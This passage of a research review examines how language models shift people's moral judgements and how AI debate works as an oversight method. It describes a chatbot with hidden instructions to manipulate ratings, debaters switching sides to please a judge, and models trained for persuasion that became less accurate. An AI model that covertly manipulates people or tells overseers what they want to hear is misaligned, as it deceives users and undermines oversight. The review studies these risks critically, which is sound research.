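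The experiment might also understate what current models can do. The models that wrote the emotional versions were modest even for 2025, and readers reported feeling no emotion in nearly half of their responses. A model better at evoking the intended emotion could have a larger effect, or it could make the attempt more obvious.

### Telling fair appeals from unfair ones

A judge who ignored all emotional wording would penalise honest appeals. A description that makes readers pity caged hens is fair if the cages cause severe suffering, but misleading if the hens are comfortable.

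Chen and Eger (2026), in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, paired emotional arguments with background information (1,176 pairs) and had people rate how justified each appeal was given that information. In some pairs, a model had altered the background, for example by replacing a United Nations report with an anonymous tweet.

Ratings of how justified an emotional appeal was depended most on whether its strength matched the seriousness of the situation and whether it was socially acceptable. People didn't necessarily rate stronger appeals as less justified, and they didn't always completely reject an appeal when the background gave the argument no logical support.

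The researchers then asked GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 to predict these ratings. The models' predictions correlated only weakly with people's judgements, especially on the questions about emotion. If models like these judged a debate, they could reward emotional appeals that people consider unfair or penalise ones that people consider fair.

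## Experiments on changing people's moral judgements

Most of the experiments described so far were about opinions on policies or beliefs about facts. A smaller group of studies, most of them from 2026, were about moral judgements, such as whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five. They show that a few minutes with a model can shift these judgements. Most of them didn't compare emotional arguments with logical ones, so they provide much less evidence about which strategy works best.

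### Models that argue from duties or consequences

Several of these studies rely on the contrast between deontology and utilitarianism. In deontology, an act is right or wrong depending on whether it follows moral rules, such as the rule against killing. In utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. The two views conflict when breaking a rule would do more good than following it.

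In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) instructed one version of GPT-4o to follow deontological principles and another to follow utilitarian ones. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, chosen at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a model.

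In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the better overall outcome, so the two views conflict. In the other ten, a similar act would achieve less, so both views reject it. A method called process dissociation uses the two sets to estimate a person's deontological and utilitarian inclinations separately. If N is the share of no-conflict dilemmas in which someone rejects the harm, and C is the share of conflict dilemmas in which they reject it, then:

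- Utilitarian score: U = N − C
- Deontological score: D = C / (1 − U)

If someone rejects the harm in nine of the ten no-conflict dilemmas and five of the ten conflict dilemmas, their utilitarian score is U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and their deontological score is D = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83. U measures how much the benefits of an act change the person's answers. D measures how often the person rejects harm when the benefits don't determine the answer.

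Lyu and colleagues report the scores on a standardised scale, where 0 is about average:

| Model's principles | Score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

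Each model raised people's scores for its own view and had no significant effect on their scores for the other view. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by d = 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, both large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. People had kept about 72% of the rise in the deontological score and 81% in the utilitarian score.

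The researchers conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the final test used the same 20 dilemmas, so some participants may have just remembered and repeated their previous answers. A final test with new dilemmas would have shown whether the model had changed people's general moral outlook or only their verdicts on the cases it had discussed with them.

The second study involved 274 Americans and added a control group that judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with this group, the deontological model again shifted people towards deontological principles (d = 0.77) and the utilitarian model towards utilitarian ones (d = 0.67). Everyone then rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not argued about, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists.

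Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each model changed policy views by changing people's moral scores. The deontological model's effect on deontological scores reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian model had no significant effect of this kind. The researchers had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people who focus on moral rules would be wary of endorsing any new policy that might violate one, while people who focus on consequences could still disagree about what those would be.

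However, each of these estimates multiplies two numbers, and only the first comes from random assignment. The group that talked to the deontological model scored 0.63 higher on the deontological scale than the control group. The estimated effect on support for abortion rights was −0.52 points, so each extra unit on that scale goes with about 0.52 / 0.63 ≈ 0.83 points less support. This second number is a correlation, and people with high deontological scores may oppose abortion for other reasons, such as religion. The evidence that the conversations changed views on policy is therefore weaker than the evidence that they changed verdicts on the dilemmas.

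The deontological model may also have made people more likely to say no in general. This would raise their deontological scores, which increase when people reject more of the harmful acts of both kinds, and reduce their support for all 11 policies, regardless of the policies' political leaning.

This study can't show whether appeals to duty persuade better than appeals to consequences. In the dilemmas where duty and consequences conflict, the models argued for opposite verdicts, so the kind of argument and the conclusion changed together.

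### A chatbot that pushed ratings towards the middle

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested covert persuasion on 53 people in Hong Kong. The participants rated the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9. These included a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class.

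Participants rated each act and then chatted with a bot. For four of the acts, they spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating. For the other four, they chatted with a different bot about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They rated each act again straight after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the acts a third time about two weeks later.

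The persuasive chatbot had instructions to stay calm, use evidence and never reveal which way it was pushing. To make someone stricter, it asked about foreseeable harm and neglected duties. To make someone more lenient, it raised the pressures on the wrongdoer or asked whether the damage could be undone.

The chatbot tried to lower ratings that began above 5 and raise those that began below 5. Ratings that began high fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people with complete data whose ratings began low, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67.

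Extreme ratings also tend to move towards the middle without any persuasion, an effect known as regression to the mean. Someone who usually rates an act 7 may give it 8 on a day when they feel unusually strict. Their next rating will probably be lower even if nobody argues with them. Low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot pushed each rating in the same direction as regression would, except when the rating was exactly 5.

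The average rating of the control acts barely changed, but regression to the mean could still have occurred, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ratings cancel out in an average. Teng and colleagues therefore compared the ratings the chatbot tried to lower, and those it tried to raise, with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. Only the ratings the chatbot tried to change moved significantly over the five minutes, and the difference from the controls was significant in both directions (p = 0.045 for lowering and p = 0.008 for raising). This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect. But the control conversations weren't about the acts, so part of the effect could come from thinking about an act for five minutes rather than from the chatbot's arguments.

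The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. By the follow-up, the control ratings that had started above 5 had fallen significantly, while the persuaded ratings had barely changed. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that persuasion lasted, but it means that the gap between the groups was narrowing. Suppose both groups start at 7.5. If the persuaded ratings fall to 7.0 and stay there, while the control ratings stay at 7.5 at first and fall to 7.1 by the follow-up, the effect shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.1. Measuring the lasting effect requires comparing each group's total change from the first rating to the last, but the researchers don't report that change for these matched controls.

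Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that people didn't notice the manipulation. Asking participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to influence them would have been a better test. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how much punishment people thought the wrongdoers deserved.

### Counterarguments in the trolley problem

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge to his death. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) presented both versions to 56 younger and 74 older adults in Japan.

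Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). They then watched a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud and rated the sacrifice again. The researchers had prepared the arguments in advance with GPT-4o. The arguments were logical, drew on five perspectives and avoided emotional appeals.

In the switch case, 32% of participants changed sides, as did 37% in the footbridge case. A change of sides could be as small as a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". Every participant received a counterargument, so nobody knows how many would have changed sides if the researchers had only repeated the question. Regression to the mean may also have contributed, because every argument opposed the participant's first answer. The experimenter reminded participants of that answer before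 showing them the argument, which may have made some feel they were supposed to reconsider.

According to an influential theory, people reject pushing the man off the footbridge largely because the thought upsets them, whereas they weigh the lives more calmly in the switch case. The first ratings fitted this theory, since 65% of participants approved of diverting the trolley and only 27% approved of pushing the man. The researchers therefore expected logical arguments to change footbridge judgements less than switch judgements, but they found no significant difference. Having an emotional basis doesn't seem to have made the footbridge judgements more resistant to logical argument.

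People who had found a case difficult were more likely to change sides. In the switch case, people who had felt less confident were also more likely to change sides. General trust in AI did not predict who changed.

### Reasons or deference

A person may follow a model's moral advice because its reasons are convincing or just because the model gave it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tried to separate these two explanations using everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then learn that you could get $300 online. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

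In the first of three experiments, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to a human with a doctorate in philosophy rather than to ChatGPT made no significant difference, although people rated the human as more reliable.

In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other problems. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. It recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants to one person who asked about lazy teammates. People rated the useless chatbot far worse than the good one, but its later advice on the moral dilemma changed their answers about as much.

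In the third, 663 people received a recommendation to take the selfish option, in one of three forms:

- **Good reasons:** for example, the extra $100 could pay for education, and the uncle will probably understand.
- **No reasons:** the recommendation, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma.
- **Absurd reasons:** for example, laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

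The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while the one with absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks obviously wrong.

Good reasons may still have added something. The first two groups together moved by 8.4 points, so the good reasons must have moved people by about 9.9 points, 3 more than the bare recommendation. Based on the reported statistics, the margin of error on this difference is roughly 4 points, so good reasons could have been anything from slightly less persuasive than the bare recommendation to twice as persuasive. The restatement of the dilemma also mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason to break the promise. Even the "no reasons"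 group therefore saw a reason, and the good reasons may have added little that people hadn't already thought of.

*Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026) reports a similar result, though, from a larger experiment in which 1,269 people faced a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. Participants followed advice no more readily when it included a justification, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human. The researchers suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a hard choice.

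In the doctoral dissertation *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) gave people advice from an AI and a human at the same time. When the two conflicted, people's choices depended on what the advice recommended and how helpful it seemed, not on which adviser had given it. Reasons might therefore matter more in a debate, where deference alone can't settle the disagreement, than they do with a single adviser.

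The content of advice mattered in Wolff's other experiments too. In dilemmas about sacrificing people, deontological advice reliably increased deontological choices, but utilitarian advice had little effect. Lyu and colleagues found that both deontological and utilitarian principles shifted people's judgements, perhaps because their participants could question the model.

### Comparing emotional and logical arguments

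None of these experiments randomly assigned people to emotional or logical arguments for the same moral conclusion. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis, comes closest. It tested GPT-3.5 on whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys, which is a policy question but a strongly moral one.

The experiment randomly assigned 632 Americans to one of five groups. In four groups, the chatbot argued for kidney markets with utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments, in messages of up to 100 words. People could reply three times. The fifth group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view, which tested whether reflection alone would change it.

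Sheen predicted that emotional and narrative arguments would persuade more than the two kinds of reasoned argument. All four changed people's attitudes in the short term, with no detectable difference between them. Whether people tended to think rationally or intuitively did not affect which type worked on them. After seven weeks, only the narrative arguments still had a significant effect.

With about 126 people per group, the margin of error on the difference between two types of argument was roughly 0.25 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a small advantage for either emotion or logic. The result at seven weeks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only 449 people remained by then, and a significant effect for stories but not for the other arguments doesn't show that stories worked better.

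The chatbot also wrote different arguments for each group, so the emotional ones may have contained different facts or reasons from the logical ones. People who vividly remembered their conversation with the AI had changed their attitudes more, but remembering its argument accurately made no difference, which suggests that the reasons it gave may not have mattered much.

Two other studies varied the emotional tone of moral advice rather than its argument. *Anger Speaks Louder?* (2024) presented an AI's suggestions about moral dilemmas in bubbles that conveyed an emotion, and reported that even subtle cues like these may affect moral decisions. In a bachelor's thesis, *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, Oleksa (2026) had 108 people discuss four dilemmas with a chatbot that was warm, was neutral, or spoke as if it shared their problem. Tone had no significant overall effect, but people barely noticed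 the differences, so this was a weak test. In an exploratory analysis, the warm chatbot influenced people who started out unsure more than the neutral one did.

No published experiment seems to have compared how much an emotional case and a logical case for the same verdict on a moral dilemma change people's judgements. Chen and Eger's method of rewriting arguments to be more or less emotional could produce the arguments for such an experiment.

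### Why results about facts may not transfer

The much larger studies of policies and conspiracy theories may not be a good substitute for the missing experiment, because moral questions differ from factual ones in ways that could change which strategies work.

In the argument about caged eggs, research on hens can test whether cages cause great suffering, but not whether it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small benefit. A rule against false factual claims would therefore still let a debater argue for or against that moral premise. Correcting a lie about cages could change someone's mind if their verdict depended on the lie, but it couldn't settle the moral question.

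Information density made models more persuasive in the British study, but it can hardly explain changes of mind about the trolley problem, where the story stipulates the facts. Most real moral questions involve both facts and principles. People who disagree about caged eggs, for example, often disagree about how the hens live as well as about what is right. Even in an artificial dilemma, Lyu and colleagues note, someone may reject the harmful act because they doubt it would have the promised result.

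Resistance to persuasion may also work differently on moral questions. In Jones and colleagues' experiments on science and logic questions, confident people were harder to talk out of a right answer than a wrong one. Confidence may make moral judgements harder to change too, but without known correct answers we can't tell whether this effect is stronger for sound judgements than for mistaken ones. For the same reason, Tamura and colleagues caution against treating the reversals in their study as errors.

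Finally, intuition may play a larger part in moral judgements than in views on policy. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral verdicts through quick, emotional intuitions, and that reasoning alone often fails to change them. If so, emotional appeals could be more effective on moral questions than they have been on policy. The trolley results suggest that logical arguments can still work, but perhaps not by logic alone. Tamura and colleagues point out that people may feel two competing intuitions about a dilemma, one against causing harm and one in favour of saving more lives. A logical counterargument might succeed by strengthening whichever intuition was weaker at first. An experiment that only compared arguments labelled "emotional" with arguments labelled "logical" would not detect this, because both kinds could work by strengthening the same intuition.

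## Debates between models on moral dilemmas

In most of the experiments on moral judgement described so far, nobody argued against the model. In 2025, Carro and colleagues staged debates in which two models took opposite sides of a question, usually a moral one, and a third model judged them. When debaters could choose a side, they often took the one they expected the judge to favour, even if they had earlier said they believed the opposite. They won more often when they defended their stated beliefs, although the judge's leanings may explain much of that.

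### Finding out what a model believes

The researchers collected 300 questions without agreed answers. Two hundred came from MoralChoice, a set of moral scenarios, and 50 from MoCa, which takes its scenarios from cognitive science papers. The other 50 were contentious opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

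Each model answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its belief. The researchers then reworded the questions, asked them again, and dropped any question on which any of the four models changed its answer. This left 145 questions.

On these 145 questions, the models almost always gave the same answer each time. The researchers asked each question six times and calculated the entropy of the answers, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the six that gave a particular answer. The entropy is 0 if all six answers agree and about 0.45 if one differs. GPT-4o averaged 0.0124, equivalent to one answer in six differing on only four of the 145 questions (4 × 0.45 / 145 ≈ 0.0124). A consistent answer isn't necessarily a belief in the human sense, and Carro and colleagues call their own method relatively weak.

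Dropping more than half the questions probably also removed many of the hardest dilemmas. The remaining questions include whether a judge should take a bribe to release a defendant and whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have. Others that remain are harder, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a difficult time and needs to pass.

### One dilemma from start to finish

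In one scenario, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their creation for mass destruction and must decide whether to keep working on it. The steps below follow the study's procedure, but the answers and the description of the judge are made-up examples.

1. **Belief:** o3 and GPT-4o must each take a clear stance in at most 50 words. Both say, every time, that the scientist should stop.
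2. **Description of the judge:** the researchers write a description of someone likely to disagree, such as a retired general who thinks powerful weapons keep the peace.
3. **Choice of side:** they tell o3 that its goal is to convince this judge and ask which side it wants. It chooses "keep working", so GPT-4o has to argue for stopping.
4. **Debate:** each model writes three arguments of about 200 words, and neither may concede.
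5. **Verdict:** Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model than the debaters, reads the debate, explains its reasoning and says which stance is right.

Haiku was instructed to be analytical and objective and did not play the general, so o3's assumption about the judge was wrong.

This is a sequential debate, in which o3 opens each round and GPT-4o reads o3's new argument before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both models write at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides in turn instead of choosing one. Haiku judged every debate twice, with the arguments in a different order each time, so there were four verdicts for each pair of models and 24 for the six pairs on each dilemma. If o3 won both verdicts when it argued for stopping and one of two when it argued for continuing, it scored 0.75.

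The researchers also ran consultancies, with Haiku questioning the lone model.

### Choosing the judge's side

When the models had a description of the judge, they frequently abandoned their earlier stance for the one the judge would favour, but they rarely did so without a description. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001). Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

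The models had instructions to convince the judge, so switching may just be a result of following them. It is still a persuasion strategy, but it doesn't fit any of the usual labels, because a debater can side with the general without appealing to emotion or stating anything false. Switching still counts as lying under Carro and colleagues' definition, but an opponent couldn't expose it by checking facts.

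Debaters that can choose their side can also tailor more than the models in the British study of political persuasion, which could adapt only their arguments. Irving and colleagues' game would also let debaters choose sides. Telling the judge what they already think is less useful on a factual question if the judge is wrong and the opponent can prove it, but on a moral question there may be no such proof. Assigning sides in advance would stop debaters from picking the popular one, but they could still choose arguments to suit the judge's prejudices.

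The experiment can't show whether siding with the judge wins debates. A speech written for a retired general may even have counted against a debater, since Haiku did not necessarily share the general's views.

### The last word

In the sequential debates, each pair of models met 290 times, twice on each question. If the speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of these debates, and would win more than 161 only about one time in 40. In every pairing except o3 against Gemini, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain.

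The second speaker can answer each argument in the same round, and its own final argument goes unanswered. But the first speaker had also chosen its side, often against its own belief, to please an imaginary judge. This would often have left the second speaker with the side that both models believed. If Haiku believed it too, the second speaker would have won more debates regardless of the order. To measure the advantage of speaking last, researchers would need to assign sides and speaking order independently.

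### Does believing a position help?

The researchers compared the debaters using Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. A model with rating A beats one with rating B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)). In the simultaneous debates, o3 had the highest rating (110.7), followed by Claude (12.9), GPT-4o (−35.3) and Gemini (−88.3). These ratings give o3 a 76% chance of beating Gemini, and it won 80% of the time.

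The researchers then rated each model separately for debates in which it argued for its belief and debates in which it argued against it. All four models did better when arguing for their beliefs. They also won more consultancies that way, whether or not they had chosen the side. Carro and colleagues conclude that this supports the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

However, the result depends heavily on which side the judge, Haiku, preferred. Across the 24 verdicts on each dilemma in the simultaneous debates, Haiku chose its more frequent side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model defended it. If the verdicts were coin tosses, the average would be about 58%. Haiku's average was 85.9% in the sequential debates and 77.7% in the consultancies. The researchers suspect that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial part.

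If all four debaters agreed with Haiku, the judge, about every dilemma, the side they believe in would win about 84.5% of the debates, even if believing it did nothing to improve their arguments. Having each model argue both sides wouldn't remove this problem, because the judge would still always favour the side the model believes in. The models probably don't agree with Haiku on every dilemma, but models from different companies are likely to share some moral views, such as that judges shouldn't take bribes.

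Dilemmas on which the debaters disagree would be a better test. If o3 thinks the scientist should stop and GPT-4o doesn't, the researchers could have each argue for stopping against the same opponents. The judge's preference would then affect both equally. If sincerity helps, o3 should do better than expected from its general skill.

Even a real advantage might not last, because nobody had trained these models to win debates. Carro and colleagues note that people find lying easier with practice, and a model with enough practice at arguing both sides might lose any awkwardness it has.

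### Better arguments for the unbelieved side

The researchers also had a version of GPT-5 compare individual arguments. Each comparison paired an argument a model wrote for its own belief with one the same model wrote against it. Each of the four models contributed three pairs on each of 145 questions, for a total of 1,740 comparisons per criterion.

GPT-5 rated the arguments against a model's belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence than the arguments for it (p < 0.0001 for each). It also judged them slightly more aggressive. When asked which argument attacked the opponent less, it chose the one against the model's belief 46.4% of the time.

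Oddly, the better arguments lost more debates. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and that people who lie often tell longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt whether this applies to AI. Perhaps a model arguing the less obvious side has more to explain. Defending a trainer who invents qualifications, for example, takes more explanation than criticizing one.

If Haiku had judged only on clarity, relevance and evidence, the arguments against a model's belief would probably have won more often. This again suggests that Haiku's own view of the dilemma affected its verdicts. But GPT-5 may have different standards from Haiku, and it read single arguments rather than whole debates.

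### Human judges on COVID-19 and climate change

There is better evidence that debate leads to good verdicts when the judges are human and the claims are factual. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. Either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides of a claim or a single copy argued for one side, and the judges could ask questions between rounds.

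People judged claims 4 to 10 percentage points more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy. On COVID-19, the advantage was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

In one consultancy, a model with no opponent convinced the judge that a true claim was false. The claim was that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The model, which had to argue against it, cited a real case in a restaurant in Guangzhou but blamed the direction of the airflow rather than the air conditioning itself. An opponent could have pointed out that the air conditioner was what moved the air. The judge began 75% confident that the claim was true and asked whether air conditioners don't recirculate air, but ended 100% confident that the claim was false.

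Rahman and colleagues also examined how the models argued. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate how much the arguments used each of 11 strategies, from 1 (not used) to 4 (used extensively). They counted a strategy as present if its average rating was moderate or high. The two models' ratings were moderately correlated (0.56 to 0.68). The table shows how often the main strategies appeared, first with sceptical judges and then with mainstream ones.

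| Strategy | Single adviser, wrong side | Single adviser, right side | Debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting conflicting evidence | 43%, 48% | 52%, 56% | 67%, 67% |
| Offering another explanation | 30%, 35% | 29%, 25% | 23%, 27% |
| Encouraging critical thinking | 20%, 23% | 15%, 15% | 25%, 28% |
| Pointing out fallacies or inconsistencies | 1%, 2% | 3%, 0% | 7%, 8% |
| Warning of harm | 6%, 10% | 3%, 5% | 5%, 3% |

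Debaters relied on evidence more than single advisers did. They rarely told stories, built rapport, encouraged empathy or addressed the judge's psychological needs. Advisers with the wrong answer presented conflicting evidence less often than those with the right one, and they urged the judge to think critically more often. When the evidence is against a debater, the best remaining option may be to ask the judge to question it.

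These figures show that the models used evidence, not that evidence won the debates. The list of strategies came from research on talking people out of conspiracy theories, where the obvious approach is to contradict a false belief with facts. Debaters arguing over a moral principle would have much less conflicting evidence to present. A debater who describes the facts in loaded language could also score high for evidence and low for every emotional strategy on the list.

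Rahman and colleagues also gave copies of GPT-4o the beliefs and backgrounds of the human participants and had these copies judge the claims. They were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew these descriptions and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Knowing the descriptions therefore didn't help the debaters on the wrong side overall, perhaps because both sides could use them to tailor their arguments. Unlike o3 in the example above, these debaters also couldn't choose which side to defend.

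### When weaker models replace human judges

Persona-based models did better than people in that experiment, but a larger comparison from October 2026 gives reason to doubt that models can safely replace human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares 507 human judgements with more than 75,000 from models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated facts about ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They wrote simultaneously because the earlier experiment had suggested that the second speaker has an advantage.

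Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read three rounds of debate and chose again. The researchers also asked them about a broader belief, such as whether anyone had ever developed supersonic aircraft, and balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with the wrong belief.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But their confidence rose by an average of 16 points, compared with 10 for those who read a debate.

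The two groups' final accuracy, 57.6% and 48.8%, differs by less than the margin of error of about 15 points. The evidence for debate therefore comes mainly from how people changed their minds. Accuracy rose most among people who began with the wrong broader belief, from 20% to 44.4%, which is still less than half.

The rules may have made lying unusually hard, because a debater with a false statement also had to defend the false broader belief behind it. For example, a debater had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft in order to deny that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights. Its opponent could rebut this by citing Concorde. A debater free to pick a smaller lie would be harder to catch.

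Weaker models did not benefit consistently from the same kind of debate. These are the results for several judges without any instruction about what to believe, with the human result for comparison:

| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
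| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of the models already had the right answers, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could easily lead them to a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold.

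They tested this more directly by instructing models to hold a false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The models may have been playing a role, since they were told to answer from the assigned perspective, although they were also told to revise it if they met strong reasons.

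If model judges respond to factual debates this differently from people, Haiku's verdicts on moral dilemmas are a poor guide to what people would decide. People do change their moral judgements after talking to a model, but the moral debates had no human judges.

Using several judges improved accuracy more for human judges than for model judges. When the researchers grouped human judges in threes, the majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy.

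In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion tended to spread the majority's view. When only one judge had the right answer, that judge gave it up 25.8% of the time; when only one had the wrong answer, that judge corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern (18.7% and 25.8%), although neither difference is well established for panels this small. Adding more copies of Haiku to a moral debate would therefore probably not have corrected Haiku's leanings.

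The researchers left moral and other subjective questions out of this comparison. They reasoned that a debate could change people's minds on such questions without improving their judgement, so counting changes of mind wouldn't be enough. They plan to study these questions separately, with other measures such as bias and fairness.

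## What models learn when they are trained or selected to persuade

These debaters were not trained to win, but other researchers have rewarded models for persuading, or kept only their most persuasive replies, and then checked how the models' behaviour changed. The models often became less accurate, and some learned coercive or emotive language. But in most of these experiments the audience was another model, which may not be persuaded by the same things as a person.

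### Choosing the most persuasive of several replies

People were the audience in the British study of political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to predict, in the middle of a conversation, which reply would move the listener most. They took 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far the participant's opinion moved, and used them to fine-tune a version of GPT-4o as a reward model. (Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a chosen set of examples.) In later conversations, each turn worked like this:

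1. The participant sends a message.
2. The persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies, or 20 in the third experiment.
3. The reward model reads the conversation so far and predicts how persuasive each reply would be.
4. The participant sees only the reply with the highest prediction.

This method doesn't change the persuading model, so it can only make the model's existing patterns more common. Suppose a pattern appears in 10% of the model's replies, and the reward model always scores replies with that pattern highest. The chance that at least one of 12 replies contains it is 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%, so it would appear in about 72% of the replies participants see. A pattern that appears in 0.1% of the model's replies would appear in only about 1.2% of those participants see.

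The researchers also fine-tuned the persuading model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, so that it would copy what had worked. They tested both methods on a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The table also compares two versions of GPT-4o.

| Change | Persuasive effect (pp) | Share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses Llama's replies | +2.32 | −2.22 |
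| Llama copies successful conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

The reward model raised the small Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The reward model also increased the number of checkable claims by 1.15 per conversation. At the 0.30 points per claim seen across the eight prompts, these extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points (1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35). The reward model may have mostly picked replies whose facts were better chosen or better explained. However, the per-claim rate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to replies written under the same prompt. Across all the conditions in the study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive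 effects.

Commercial models gained much less from the reward model, 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose between. The reward model compared only replies written under the same strategy prompt, so it could pick the best of several stories but couldn't replace a story with a list of facts. The experiment therefore doesn't show which of the eight strategies the reward model would favour if it compared replies across strategies.

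The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so the difference between them most likely comes from OpenAI's later training. Outsiders don't know what that training rewarded. The newer version made about three times as many claims even when it wasn't asked for facts, but this may come from training for something other than persuasion.

### Copying successful arguments

A smaller experiment found that copying does make a model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on the arguments from Anthropic's 2024 test. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. The model changed attitudes more after fine-tuning than before it (d = 0.30).

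The result may differ from the British one because of the model's starting point. The base model refused requests to be persuasive, so Dalmiere and colleagues first trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, which made it compliant. A model that has just learned to imitate conspiracy websites may need to relearn how to write a decent short argument. Copying Anthropic's dataset could teach it to do so without teaching it anything special about persuasion.

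Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did, even though the model was told to persuade and given information about each reader. Most other studies have found that arguments by models of that quality do persuade people.

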